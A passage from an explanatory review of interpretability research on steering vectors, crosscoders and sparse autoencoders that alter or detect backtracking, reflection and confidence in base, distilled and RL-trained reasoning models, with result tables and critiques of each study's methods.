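A vector that shortens reasoning can make it much less accurate if applied too strongly. When Azizi and colleagues gradually increased the strength in the distilled Qwen-7B, solutions at first became much shorter with little loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain strength, they kept getting shorter, but accuracy fell sharply. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the strength that minimised reflection did not always give the best accuracy.

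Vitenko scaled the vector relative to the activation, so at a strength of 1 the two have the same length. At that strength, Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems, so counting English words such as "Wait" will miss some of the remaining checks. At a strength of 2, Qwen3-235B-A22B began to loop and reached the token limit in 39% of attempts.

Steering in the opposite direction, towards doubt, had a similar limit. At a strength of 0.25, it nearly doubled the number of paragraphs that began with doubt, from 28.7 to 53.2 per solution, with no clear change in accuracy. At a strength of 1, 55% of solutions reached the token limit and accuracy fell by 5 points.

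### Deciding when to steer

If only some checks are useful, it makes sense to steer selectively. RISER, a 2026 method by Ye and colleagues, does this for each input. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a library of reasoning vectors combined by a small trained router. The router learns from rewards for task performance, so nobody has to label which behaviour each problem needs. In principle, it could encourage checking on a difficult proof and suppress it on simple arithmetic, which a constant vector cannot do, but it can only combine the vectors in its library. Any improvement would also depend partly on what the router has learned, so it would not show that the vectors alone contain the missing ability.

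Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Steering*, compute a new direction at each step instead of using a library. Theirs is one of the few steering experiments on models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the 1.5B and 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero models. For the 7B model, they used a sparse autoencoder trained by Venhoff and colleagues to reduce each activation to ten numbers, z. Li and colleagues then trained a small network, R, to predict from z whether a solution would end in the right answer, without labelling any reasoning behaviours.

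During generation, the method steers if R gives a low score or if the model assigned a low probability to its most likely token at the previous step. It then changes z in the direction that raises the score fastest:

z' = z + α ∇R(z) / ‖∇R(z)‖

After several such steps, the sparse autoencoder converts the total change in z back into a change in the residual stream. Li and colleagues also tested a version that steers at every token, to measure what the gate adds. These are the accuracies for the 7B model:

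| Test | Unsteered | Five examples in the prompt | Steering at every token | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 32.3% | 38.4% | 30.8% | 39.4% |
| IneqMath (inequalities) | 46.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |

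Gated steering was more accurate than steering at every token on all six tests. This was also true for the 1.5B model, where steering at every token reduced accuracy on five of the six. The individual differences are less certain than they look, because each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so a gain of 10 points is three more correct answers in a single greedy run. Across 398 matched solutions, steering changed 17.3% from wrong to right and 7.8% from right to wrong.

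The method intervened at 27.9% of tokens and increased the time per problem by 35%. The average length barely changed (2,596 tokens, compared with 2,595), but the share of solutions in which GPT-4o found course correction rose by 20 percentage points with steering. SEAL does nearly the opposite, which suggests that the best amount of correction depends on the model and on where the correction happens.

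The comparison isolates the benefit of the gate but not that of computing a new direction each time, because both versions do so and neither is compared with a constant vector. It also has no control that skips steering on the same share of tokens at random. Vitenko included such a control when testing a different gate. When a simple classifier predicted from the activation that a useful check was about to begin, that gate left the next few paragraphs unsteered. The classifier worked fairly well (AUROC 0.84), but compared with random skipping, the gate didn't clearly preserve more accuracy, and it saved only 20.1% of tokens instead of 29.5%.

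This may be because useful checks are rare. At Vitenko's rate of 1.8%, a classifier that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 30% of the other doubts would raise about 20 false alarms for every useful check it protected. Changing the direction instead of the timing did not help either. A vector built only from redundant doubts had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 with vectors built from useful doubts or from all doubts, so building vectors this way can't separate the two kinds.

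### Precision and side effects

RealControlBench tests steering on several kinds of task and measures whether the model can still do what it is meant to do. Cai and colleagues compared a plain instruction in the prompt with six common ways of constructing or applying steering vectors, including difference of means. They used one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and two others, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. They did not test SEAL, RISER or Latent Reward Steering.

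To control length, they built vectors from 64 pairs of long and short solutions and tested them on MATH-500. The table shows the vector that shortened reasoning most in each model.

| Model | Unsteered accuracy | Prompt: length and accuracy | Steering: length and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | −41.5%, 77.0% | −3.2%, 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.6% | −29.6%, 47.2% | −22.8%, 33.8% |
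| Gemma-2-9B | 48.4% | −38.4%, 43.8% | −2.3%, 48.4% |

Steering had very little effect except in Llama, where it shortened the reasoning but lost a third of the correct answers. These results are far worse than those of Azizi and colleagues. This may be partly because GPT-5.1 wrote both the long and the short solutions, so the vector captures a difference between two styles of another model. Azizi and colleagues used the reasoning model's own verbose solutions.

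Vectors were also imprecise. Prompting imposed formatting rules, such as using only lower-case letters, in 90% to 96% of cases, while the best vectors did so in 28% to 39%. No vector could make a model end its answer with a particular sentence. In tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B made the correct first decision slightly more often with one vector than with prompting (42.0% against 40.5%), but it completed the follow-up step less often (16.25% against 24.5%).

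Steering for accuracy had mixed results. All five vector methods that Cai and colleagues tried on Qwen3-8B improved its score on held-out MATH-500 problems, by 1.4 to 2.9 points, but none improved its score on AMC 2023. In Llama, two methods improved both scores, but each reduced the number of correct answers on AIME 2024 from two to one.

Whether a vector improves accuracy can depend on where in the network it is applied. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) instructed ordinary chat models to answer mathematics problems without explanation. They then steered individual attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, along the difference between correct and incorrect attempts. When they chose the heads with the greatest predicted effect on the first word of the answer, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 16 points on average. The steered models typically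 began with "To" and wrote a short derivation. They were nearly as accurate as models prompted to reason step by step, and used 20% to 70% fewer tokens.

An older method chooses the heads whose activations best predict a correct answer. On MATH-500, it reduced accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B.

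## The backtracking direction in base and reasoning models

Most of the vectors described so far came from models that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. To find out whether a base model contains anything similar, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, took one backtracking vector from the base model Llama-3.1-8B and another from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the distilled model that DeepSeek made from that base model. Both vectors made the distilled model backtrack more often, but neither made the base model backtrack.

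### Taking the vector before backtracking begins

The distilled model generated reasoning for 300 prompts in ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the distilled model backtracked. The researchers then ran the distilled model's texts through both it and the base model, and recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32.

Each vector is again a difference of means, but the tokens come from an earlier point than in Venhoff and colleagues' procedure. Ward and colleagues averaged over the tokens from 13 to 8 places before the backtracking sentence, which usually fall near the start of the previous sentence. In one trace, about an ant crossing a cube, the model writes that unfolding the cube "could show multiple possible paths, but I need to find the shortest one", then begins the next sentence with "Wait". The averaged tokens are roughly the words "multiple possible paths, but I".

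The team tried a range of windows and found that the vector from this one produced more backtracking in the distilled model than a vector from the backtracking sentence itself. (In a blog post, Ward, Lin and colleagues give a slightly different window of five tokens, starting 12 before the sentence.) The model has not yet written "Wait" at this point, so the vector cannot simply record that word. It could still reflect something about the wording of the previous sentence, such as hedging.

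### Two vectors in two models

| | Added to the base model | Added to the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Vector from the distilled model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

Steering the distilled model with the base model's vector worked about as well as steering it with its own. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. This is not due to chance, since two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 in magnitude. But some similarity is expected because one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other and both read the same text. The steering result is better evidence that the models share a direction, because it shows that the distilled model responds to the base model's vector.

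The researchers measured backtracking by the share of output words that were "wait" or "hmm", and checked this measure against GPT-4o's labels. Without steering, GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences that matched these keywords as backtracking. At the highest steering strength in this check, it labelled 48% that way. If GPT-4o's labels are right, the word count overstates the increase in backtracking by about 30% at that strength, so the effect would be smaller but still present. When the researchers judged the sentences themselves, they accepted about 83% of the keyword matches as backtracking, and found that GPT-4o had sometimes labelled backtracking as uncertainty.

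The measure may be less reliable for the base model, because a base model that reconsiders its approach without writing "wait" or "hmm" would score zero. There is some evidence that base models use other words. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a base model writes "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences" at the eighth step of a numbered solution. The left-hand column of the table therefore shows that the base model didn't start to backtrack in the distilled model's style, but it is weaker evidence that the base model never reconsidered anything.

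### Simpler explanations

Any large change to a model's activations might disturb its reasoning enough to make it backtrack. Ward and colleagues therefore steered the distilled model in five other ways. They added the mean activation, random noise, a multiple of each activation to itself, and vectors for two other behaviours, deduction and initialization. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these. The comparison with the deduction and initialization vectors is the most useful, because the team built them from the same kind of labelled sentences as the backtracking vector.

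Noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, and Ward and colleagues had the impression that the model backtracked more while its text stayed coherent. In their blog post, they call this effect small compared with the vector's and don't explain it. Noise may cause later layers to process the earlier reasoning as slightly wrong, and the distilled model may have learned to check its work when this happens. If so, a general readiness to backtrack could account for part of the response to any vector, although the weaker results for the other vectors suggest that it is not the main cause.

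The vector might also work by directly raising the score of the word "wait". To test this, the team applied the logit lens to the vector v and averaged the resulting scores over the set B of all tokens that contain "wait" or "but". With W as the output matrix, the average is

s(v) = (1/|B|) Σ (Wv)_t, summed over the tokens t in B

For the layer-10 vector from the base model, this score was not significantly positive with either model's output matrix. Vectors from later layers did promote these words, but they were less effective for steering. The best vector therefore seems to influence a step before the choice of word. But the logit lens skips the remaining 22 layers, so the test rules out only that the vector directly makes "wait" more likely. Some mechanism in those layers must turn the direction into backtracking in the distilled model, and the base model apparently lacks this mechanism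 or doesn't use it in the same way.

Finally, Ward and colleagues tested whether the direction predicts backtracking without steering. They measured how strongly it was present at each token of ordinary solutions by the distilled model. The direction was active across much of the text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. It is clearly a poor detector of backtracking, though these were case studies and give no overall accuracy figure.

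A vector can work well for steering and still be a poor detector. For example, if readings along the direction followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 and were on average 1 higher just before backtracking, a token from before backtracking would have a higher reading than an ordinary token only about 59% of the time, where 50% is chance. A difference of means could still find this direction by averaging over many examples, and steering could then raise the reading by 8, far more than the average difference of 1. This would fit the finding that moderate steering strengths worked and small ones did not. The researchers suggest another explanation, compatible with this one, that the model combines several signals to decide when to backtrack and this direction is only one of them.

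### A shared representation without the behaviour

Of the three claims about base models, the representation claim gets some support from this experiment. While reading reasoning it did not generate, the base model computes something that can lead the distilled model to backtrack. But the vector detects backtracking poorly, so it probably does not cleanly represent whether backtracking is about to occur. The steering claim fails for this vector, because adding it to the base model did not produce backtracking. Ward and colleagues therefore describe the result as an existence proof for reasoning-related representations in base models, and conclude that training repurposed an existing direction.

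It is harder to tell what training added. The base model may already be able to backtrack, and distillation may only have connected this direction to that ability. Or distillation may have taught the model both how and when to backtrack. In either case, adding the direction to the base model would do nothing, so the two-by-two result cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test is to search for any vector that makes the base model backtrack, even one very different from this direction. Venhoff and colleagues later trained such vectors for whole sets of reasoning behaviours, but on the same two Llama models their hybrid model recovered essentially none of the accuracy gap. That is consistent with the failure to steer the base model here. Both results concern a distilled model, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

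Zhu and colleagues got a more positive result with Qwen2.5, a different family of base models. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected on its work in 0.6% of cases when it wrote its own solutions. When it continued a distilled model's solution from the point where the distilled model had reflected, it reflected in 18.6% of cases, while the distilled model did so almost every time. The increase shows that the base model can reflect in a suitable context, though part of the increase may come from imitating the style of the text.

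The team also built a reflection vector v. They compared activations at the token just before "wait" with activations at tokens of the same form, such as full stops, that no reflection followed within the next 100 tokens. This controls for punctuation, which a simple average would not. They then steered with

h' = h + αv(h · v)

This formula scales the added vector by h · v, whereas the usual one adds a fixed amount. It therefore amplifies an existing signal and changes almost nothing when h · v is close to zero.

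| Model on MATH-500 | Unsteered | "Wait" appended | Reflection vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5% (1,515 tokens) | 29.6% (3,993) | 36.9% (1,836) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% (1,294 tokens) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) |

In the middle column, the researchers appended "wait" when the model finished early, to make it continue. This produced the longest solutions but only small gains, so the vector's benefit is not simply due to length. But the results cover accuracy and length, not how often the steered base models reflected. The unsteered scores are also low. Venhoff and colleagues measured 39.1% and 63.9% for unsteered base models of the same sizes and family, which is higher than the steered scores in the table. The two teams used different prompts and grading, and some of the improvement from steering could come from the base models answering in a more suitable form.

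### Whether the direction represents confidence

If the distilled model uses the base model's direction as a signal to backtrack, the direction may represent uncertainty. Ward and colleagues investigated this but reached no firm conclusion. Cheng and colleagues instead extracted a confidence direction, then tested whether it affects backtracking. Their experiments focused on sentences in which a 32B reasoning model proposes an answer.

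The table shows the share of proposals immediately followed by a backtracking word, such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm", across five sets of questions.

| Model | After an earlier proposal | After the final proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.8% | 1.9% |

The contrast is partly a matter of definition. A model that writes "Wait" after an answer usually proposes another, so the first no longer counts as final. The models proposed an answer about five to nine times per solution, but between 84% and 89% of solutions contained only one distinct answer. Backtracking in this experiment therefore usually means rechecking the same answer, which is a looser sense than abandoning one approach for another.

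The confidence and commitment vectors both affect backtracking, but they are nearly perpendicular and differ in their effect on stated confidence. Their cosine similarity never exceeded 0.122 in any of the layers compared across the three models. In the distilled model, going from full negative to full positive steering with the confidence vector changed the model's rating of its own confidence by 6.1 points on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with only 0.6 points for the commitment vector.

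Cheng and colleagues tested two alternative explanations for the confidence vector's effect on backtracking. The first was that the model's confidence ratings might simply reflect how likely it was to backtrack. To test this, they built a vector directly from proposals with a high or low probability of a backtracking word. In the distilled model, this vector affected backtracking even more strongly than the confidence vector but changed stated confidence by only 1.1 points. The second explanation was that the confidence vector tracked position, since confidence tends to rise towards the end of a solution. Matching the high- and low-confidence examples by position removed 83% of the positional difference and kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

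Confident wording does not seem to be responsible either. Replacing an earlier proposal with a confidently worded one changed the probability of a backtracking word by between −6.2 and +1.0 percentage points, while steering the last token of the original sentence with the confidence vector at full strength lowered that probability by 48 to 71 points. When the team steered continuously towards low confidence after an earlier proposal, the models also made three to six more proposals on average than without steering.

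The base model's direction could therefore plausibly represent confidence, but the two experiments have not been connected. They used different models and took vectors at different positions, and Cheng and colleagues did not extract a confidence vector from a base model. A direct test would be to extract one from Llama-3.1-8B as it reads the distilled model's reasoning, compare it with the backtracking vector, and add it to the distilled model. There is reason for some caution about the outcome, because the low similarity between confidence and commitment shows that two vectors can both produce backtracking while representing different things.

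There is also a difference between the three models when nobody steers them. At each proposal, the researchers measured the activation along the confidence direction and compared it with whether the proposal was final. The rank correlation was 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen3-32B, but zero in the distilled model. Steering the distilled model with this direction nevertheless worked very well. As in the Llama experiment, a distilled model responded strongly to a direction that did not predict its own decisions well. (The direction did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models, so it was not irrelevant in the distilled one.)

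Olmo 3 and Qwen3-32B both went through reinforcement learning, and Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether this training strengthens the link between confidence and commitment. The present comparison cannot show that it does, because the models also differ in their base models and training data. Separating these causes would require measurements at several stages of one model's training.

### Features that raise or lower the probability of "wait"

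Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the same Llama pair as Ward and colleagues without first choosing a behaviour. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. It takes the activations of the base model, a_B, and the reasoning model, a_R, for the same token at layer 15 and computes the strengths of 32,768 features:

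f = ReLU(W_B a_B + W_R a_R + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training encourages most features to be inactive. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation from f, using a separate vector for each feature in each model. A feature belongs mainly to one model if its vector is long for that model and very short for the other, and the models share it if the two vectors have similar lengths.

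To find the features that matter for "wait", the team took 620 solutions by the distilled model and cut each one off just before the word first appeared. With M as the total probability of "wait" in its various spellings, and g as the gradient of M with respect to the activation, they estimated the contribution of feature j as

m_j ≈ f_j (v_j · g)

where v_j is the feature's vector in the reasoning model. This is the same approximation as in attribution patching. If a feature has a strength of 2 and v_j · g is 0.03, removing it should lower the probability of "wait" by about 6 percentage points. The researchers kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

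Many features in both groups were shared between the models, which fits the idea that the distilled model reuses what the base model already had. But both groups also contained features specific to the distilled model, and these were more common among the features that lower the probability of "wait". None of the 50 features that raise it were specific to the base model. These results suggest that distillation reused old features and also added new ones, including some for not backtracking. They are tentative, because Troitskii and colleagues warn that crosscoders sometimes assign features to the wrong category.

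Steering with the features that raise the probability of "wait" often produced only a string of "wait"s, and the team suspects that these features mostly just control the word. The features that lower it had more varied effects. With some of them, the model returned to its first approach or repeatedly expressed uncertainty, and with one it began to recall irrelevant facts. A low probability of "wait" can therefore mean that the model is about to finish or that it is about to do something else. All of these examples came from a single problem, finding three primes that add up to 100.

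The researchers tested four features more widely on 100 MATH-500 problems, steering only the first 100 tokens. Accuracy was 81% without steering. It was 79% to 84% with the three features that make "wait" less likely, and 61% with the one that makes it more likely. All four features made the median solution longer, by 21% to 45%, but the extra reasoning again did not clearly improve the answers.

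Ward and colleagues' direction comes from an earlier layer and from tokens well before the word "wait", and it does not directly make that word more likely. The features that Troitskii and colleagues found to raise "wait" act immediately before it and often have little other effect. An early signal inherited from the base model may feed into these later features, some of them new. Nobody has yet traced such a connection through the intermediate layers, and Troitskii and colleagues leave this to future work.

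## Finding reasoning behaviours with sparse autoencoders

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the behaviours in advance. The first steering procedure, for example, had six labels, none of which covered arithmetic or dividing a problem into parts, so GPT-4o had to give such sentences another label, probably "deduction". A hand-made list includes only the behaviours its authors noticed, which can distort conclusions about training. If the list omits an operation that the base model lacks, tests of the listed behaviours will make the base model look more capable than it is.

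In their 2026 paper, Venhoff and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the categories, and used a language model only to name them afterwards.

### A small dictionary as a clustering method

The researchers collected the reasoning that models wrote for 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering subjects from law to physics. They split it at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks into 430,122 sentences, about 36 per question. They then averaged the activations at a given layer over the tokens in each sentence to get one vector, x, per sentence.

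The SAE converts x into n feature strengths, z, and uses them to rebuild x:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the K strengths with the largest magnitude and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is a learned direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of K directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b to minimise the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Suppose n is 5, K is 3 and the encoder produces (4, 0.5, 2, −0.3, 1). TopK turns this into (4, 0, 2, 0, 1), and the sentence is assigned to category 1 because feature 1 is the strongest.

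Venhoff and colleagues set K to 3, assuming that a sentence involves one to three kinds of reasoning, and tried dictionaries of 5 to 50 features. SAEs in interpretability research usually have far more features than the activation has entries, so a feature can represent a single word or topic. Here, a dictionary of ten features has to reconstruct vectors of 1,536 numbers in the 1.5B models. If three of the ten are active in each sentence, the average feature is active in about 129,000 sentences. A feature that was active only for one rare phrase would barely reduce the error, so training favours directions along which large groups of sentences differ.

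This is why such a small SAE acts as a clustering method. If K were 1 and every strength were fixed at 1, it would resemble k-means clustering, which represents each item by the centre of its group. With three features of varying strength, the SAE groups sentences by the directions they share. But nothing in the training objective is specific to reasoning, so the groups can also reflect subject matter or layout.

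### Naming and scoring the categories

OpenAI's o4-mini named each category after reading the 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same cluster. It also described what each category included and excluded. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the categories still don't come from a hand-made list, because the SAE formed the groups before o4-mini named them.

That is true of the groups but less so of their names. The prompt required a "cognitive function" for the sentences, so o4-mini had to give one even if they only shared a topic. An optional part of the prompt also included five example categories, which may be why the descriptions of very different categories repeatedly exclude the same things, such as plans, assumptions, definitions and expressions of uncertainty.

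GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, then scored each set of categories in three ways.

| Score | Task for GPT-4.1-mini | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Decide which of a mixed set of sentences match a category's description | Average F1 over the categories |
| Completeness | Rate how well a sentence fits its assigned category, from 0 to 10 | Average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Rate how similar two categories are in function, from 0 to 10 | Share of pairs with a rating below 5 |

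F1 combines precision P, the share of accepted sentences that really belong to the category, with recall R, the share of the category's sentences that GPT-4.1-mini accepted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The completeness score is a weak test for missing categories. If 1% of sentences involved backtracking and no category described them, even rating them all zero would lower the average by at most 0.01.

The overall score is the average of the three. It generally rose with the number of categories, but the gains slowed at around 10 to 20, and the researchers chose dictionaries of 5 to 15 features for individual models. Before comparing configurations, they rescaled each score so that a model's worst configuration received 0 and its best received 1. This rescaling works for choosing a configuration within one model, but removes differences in quality between models. Venhoff and colleagues nevertheless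 cite these scores as evidence that the categories are about equally good for RL-trained and distilled models, and use this to explain why steering works better for the RL-trained ones.

### The categories in one RL-trained model

These are the ten categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, from layer 20 of 28. Most of the examples are shortened.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Stating background knowledge | "Collagenase is an enzyme produced by S. aureus" |
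| Outline headings | "War and Security Studies:" |
| Performing calculation steps | "Now, perform the multiplication:" |
| Calculation steps | A line of numerical working |
| Listing given data | "The cash price of the motorcycle is $275." |
| Recalling standard equations | "The heat transfer rate can also be expressed using the heat transfer coefficient" |
| Conclusion statements | "Therefore, the percentage of the man's daily energy requirement" |
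| Issue spotting | "the city can pursue the chef for damages" |
| Stepwise analysis | "Let's break down the question" |
| Conceptual elaboration | "it can lead to a breakdown in social cohesion" |

Some of these are recognisable operations, such as recalling an equation. Others are less clearly kinds of reasoning, such as outline headings, which are a matter of layout, and issue spotting, which covers only legal questions. Two of the ten categories are about carrying out calculations, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' warning that their categories lean towards mathematics.

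There is no category for backtracking, doubt or checking, and the same is true of the 0.5B and 1.5B Open-Reasoner-Zero models. The distilled Qwen-1.5B, by contrast, has categories for signals of re-evaluation ("Wait, but wait."), acknowledging uncertainty and validating steps ("That seems right."). The RL-trained models may still reconsider at times, since a behaviour that occurs in few sentences would be unlikely to have its own feature when there are only ten.

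These categories affect the comparison between training methods because Venhoff and colleagues later use them to decide how to steer base models. For the smaller RL-trained models, the vectors mainly have to produce the ordinary steps of a written solution, while for several distilled models they also have to produce doubt and self-correction. The ordinary steps may be easier to induce because base models were trained on many written solutions.

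### Stability and human checks

An SAE can learn different features from the same data if training starts from different random values. To measure how much the features vary, Venhoff and colleagues trained an SAE for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B five times. For every two runs, they paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as matched if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. On average, 93.3% of features matched, ranging from 80% to 100%. An earlier study by Paulo and Belrose found a rate of about 30% for large SAEs.

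This result is harder to interpret because the decoder directions within a single SAE were almost parallel, with cosine similarities consistently close to 1, even though they supposedly represented different categories. If that was also true of the SAEs in the stability test, a feature might have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with almost any feature from another run. The test didn't compare matched pairs with randomly chosen ones, which would have shown how much this matters.

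Nearly parallel directions can still separate categories. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but their second and third entries distinguish them. The same could be true here if all sentences share a large component. Because the cosine similarities were uninformative, Venhoff and colleagues used the categories' meanings to judge independence instead. The independence score therefore shows that o4-mini wrote distinct descriptions, not that the model being studied represents the categories separately.

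When people checked the three scores, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with them was modest overall (about 0.5) but between 0.80 and 0.92 on well-defined categories. The choice of layer and dictionary size still depends on fairly noisy judgements.

The names did better. One person read the sentences in 15 categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and named them without seeing o4-mini's labels. Eight names matched, six partly matched and one did not. (The final set for this model has ten categories, so neither this check nor the stability test, which also used 15 features, covered exactly the set in the table.)

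In the imperfect matches, the person tended to name the subject matter and o4-mini the type of reasoning. For example, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" where o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues take this as a sign that o4-mini captured the more relevant level of description. But o4-mini was told to look for a cognitive function, and the person may have correctly noticed that the sentences were mostly about physics.

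### Searching a large SAE for reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, took nearly the opposite approach. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on individual tokens at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then searched it for features that respond to reasoning words. To find the words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems. They removed words common in books and chose ten of the rest by hand.

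For each feature i, they computed its share of the SAE's total average activation near these words, p_i, and its share everywhere else, q_i. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. The score is

ReasonScore_i = p_i · H_i^0.7 − q_i

The entropy H_i is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one, so the score penalises single-word detectors. The team inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

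They then steered with these 46 features. On MATH-500, nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. The team kept the best nine for later tests, so the features' later gains on MATH-500 are partly a result of selection. The largest gain on any test was on AIME 2024, where one feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. The model wrote slightly less with this feature, so longer reasoning can't explain the improvement.

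Galichin and colleagues also concluded that the features are absent from the base model. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary text, then continued training it on different combinations of model and text. They counted a feature as present if the resulting SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
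| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| Distilled | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning | 4% |
| Distilled | Reasoning | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

This result need not conflict with Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector from the same base model, because the two methods measure different things. A difference of means can pick up a weak or mixed signal, whereas here a single SAE feature has to reappear in nearly the same direction. The SAE method also missed at least 40% of the features in the distilled model, where they should all have been present, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce false negatives. Still, the large difference between 4% and 60% suggests that distillation changed these features considerably. The experiment did not cover a model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

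### The cue-word objection

A feature that responds to all ten reasoning words may still only detect words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that SAEs are prone to this, and support the argument with a simple model. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning is

h = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies between different ways of expressing the same reasoning, spread evenly over m other directions. Many SAEs, including that of Galichin and colleagues, keep most features inactive by adding a penalty to the reconstruction error, here λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The SAE then represents the cue with strength max(a − λ/2, 0). The share of the varying part that it captures, measured by squared length, is on average at most

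√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

With a and b equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.5, the cue keeps 75% of its strength. The limit for the varying part is 48% if m is 16 and 1.4% if m is 100. The result is similar for TopK, where the SAE captures at most about 5% of the varying part if K is 3 and m is 1,000. Ma and colleagues present this as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

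The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each, the team selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text, for example by adding three at the start. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. The upper figure includes small effects and counts a feature if any of several ways of inserting the tokens worked. With Galichin and colleagues' own SAE, 77 of the 100 features responded on one dataset, 46 of them with a large effect, and 59 responded on the other, 25 of them with a large effect.

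For features that did not respond, the team used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, to look for counterexamples. The model generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it reached at least half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

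This is strong evidence against naming a feature "reflection" just because it is active in reflective text, but weaker evidence that SAEs contain nothing about reasoning. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature. No feature passed, so the results do not show that the test could recognise a genuine reasoning feature. The inputs were also only 64 tokens long, which may be too short for a feature that detects errors in an argument. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning information could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning behind it.

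The experiments also did not test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected, because Ma and colleagues ranked features differently. They did not test the small SAEs of Venhoff and colleagues either. Those SAEs should be less sensitive to cue words, because averaging over a sentence dilutes the effect of any one word, and because their features are not selected for separating reasoning from other text, a criterion that favours cue words.

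But wording seems to matter in the small SAEs too. The leading example of "stepwise analysis" in Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B begins with "Let's break down", one of the openings that wrongly activated features in Ma and colleagues' tests. The categories for both 1.5B models come from layer 4 of 28, and early layers mostly process wording.

Paraphrasing would be a direct test here too. If "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" and "The previous result needs another look" fall into the same SAE category, that category probably reflects checking. If they don't, a vector trained for one of their categories could still improve a base model's answers, but the improvement would be only indirect evidence that the base model can check its work. It would be more direct evidence that the model can continue a certain kind of sentence.

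## Building a hybrid of base and reasoning model

Venhoff and colleagues tested the steering claim by building a hybrid model. A base model writes the text, while a reasoning model determines when to steer it and towards which kind of reasoning step. They call this constructive model diffing, because they try to rebuild the difference between the two models from interpretable parts. One part is a set of category vectors, each trained to make the base model produce one kind of step. The other is the reasoning heuristic, the rule for when to use each vector. If the base model solves far more problems with these additions, it could probably already carry out the steps and mainly lacked the rule.

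The first version of the paper, in October 2025, trained and applied the vectors differently. The 2026 version works as follows.

### Training the category vectors

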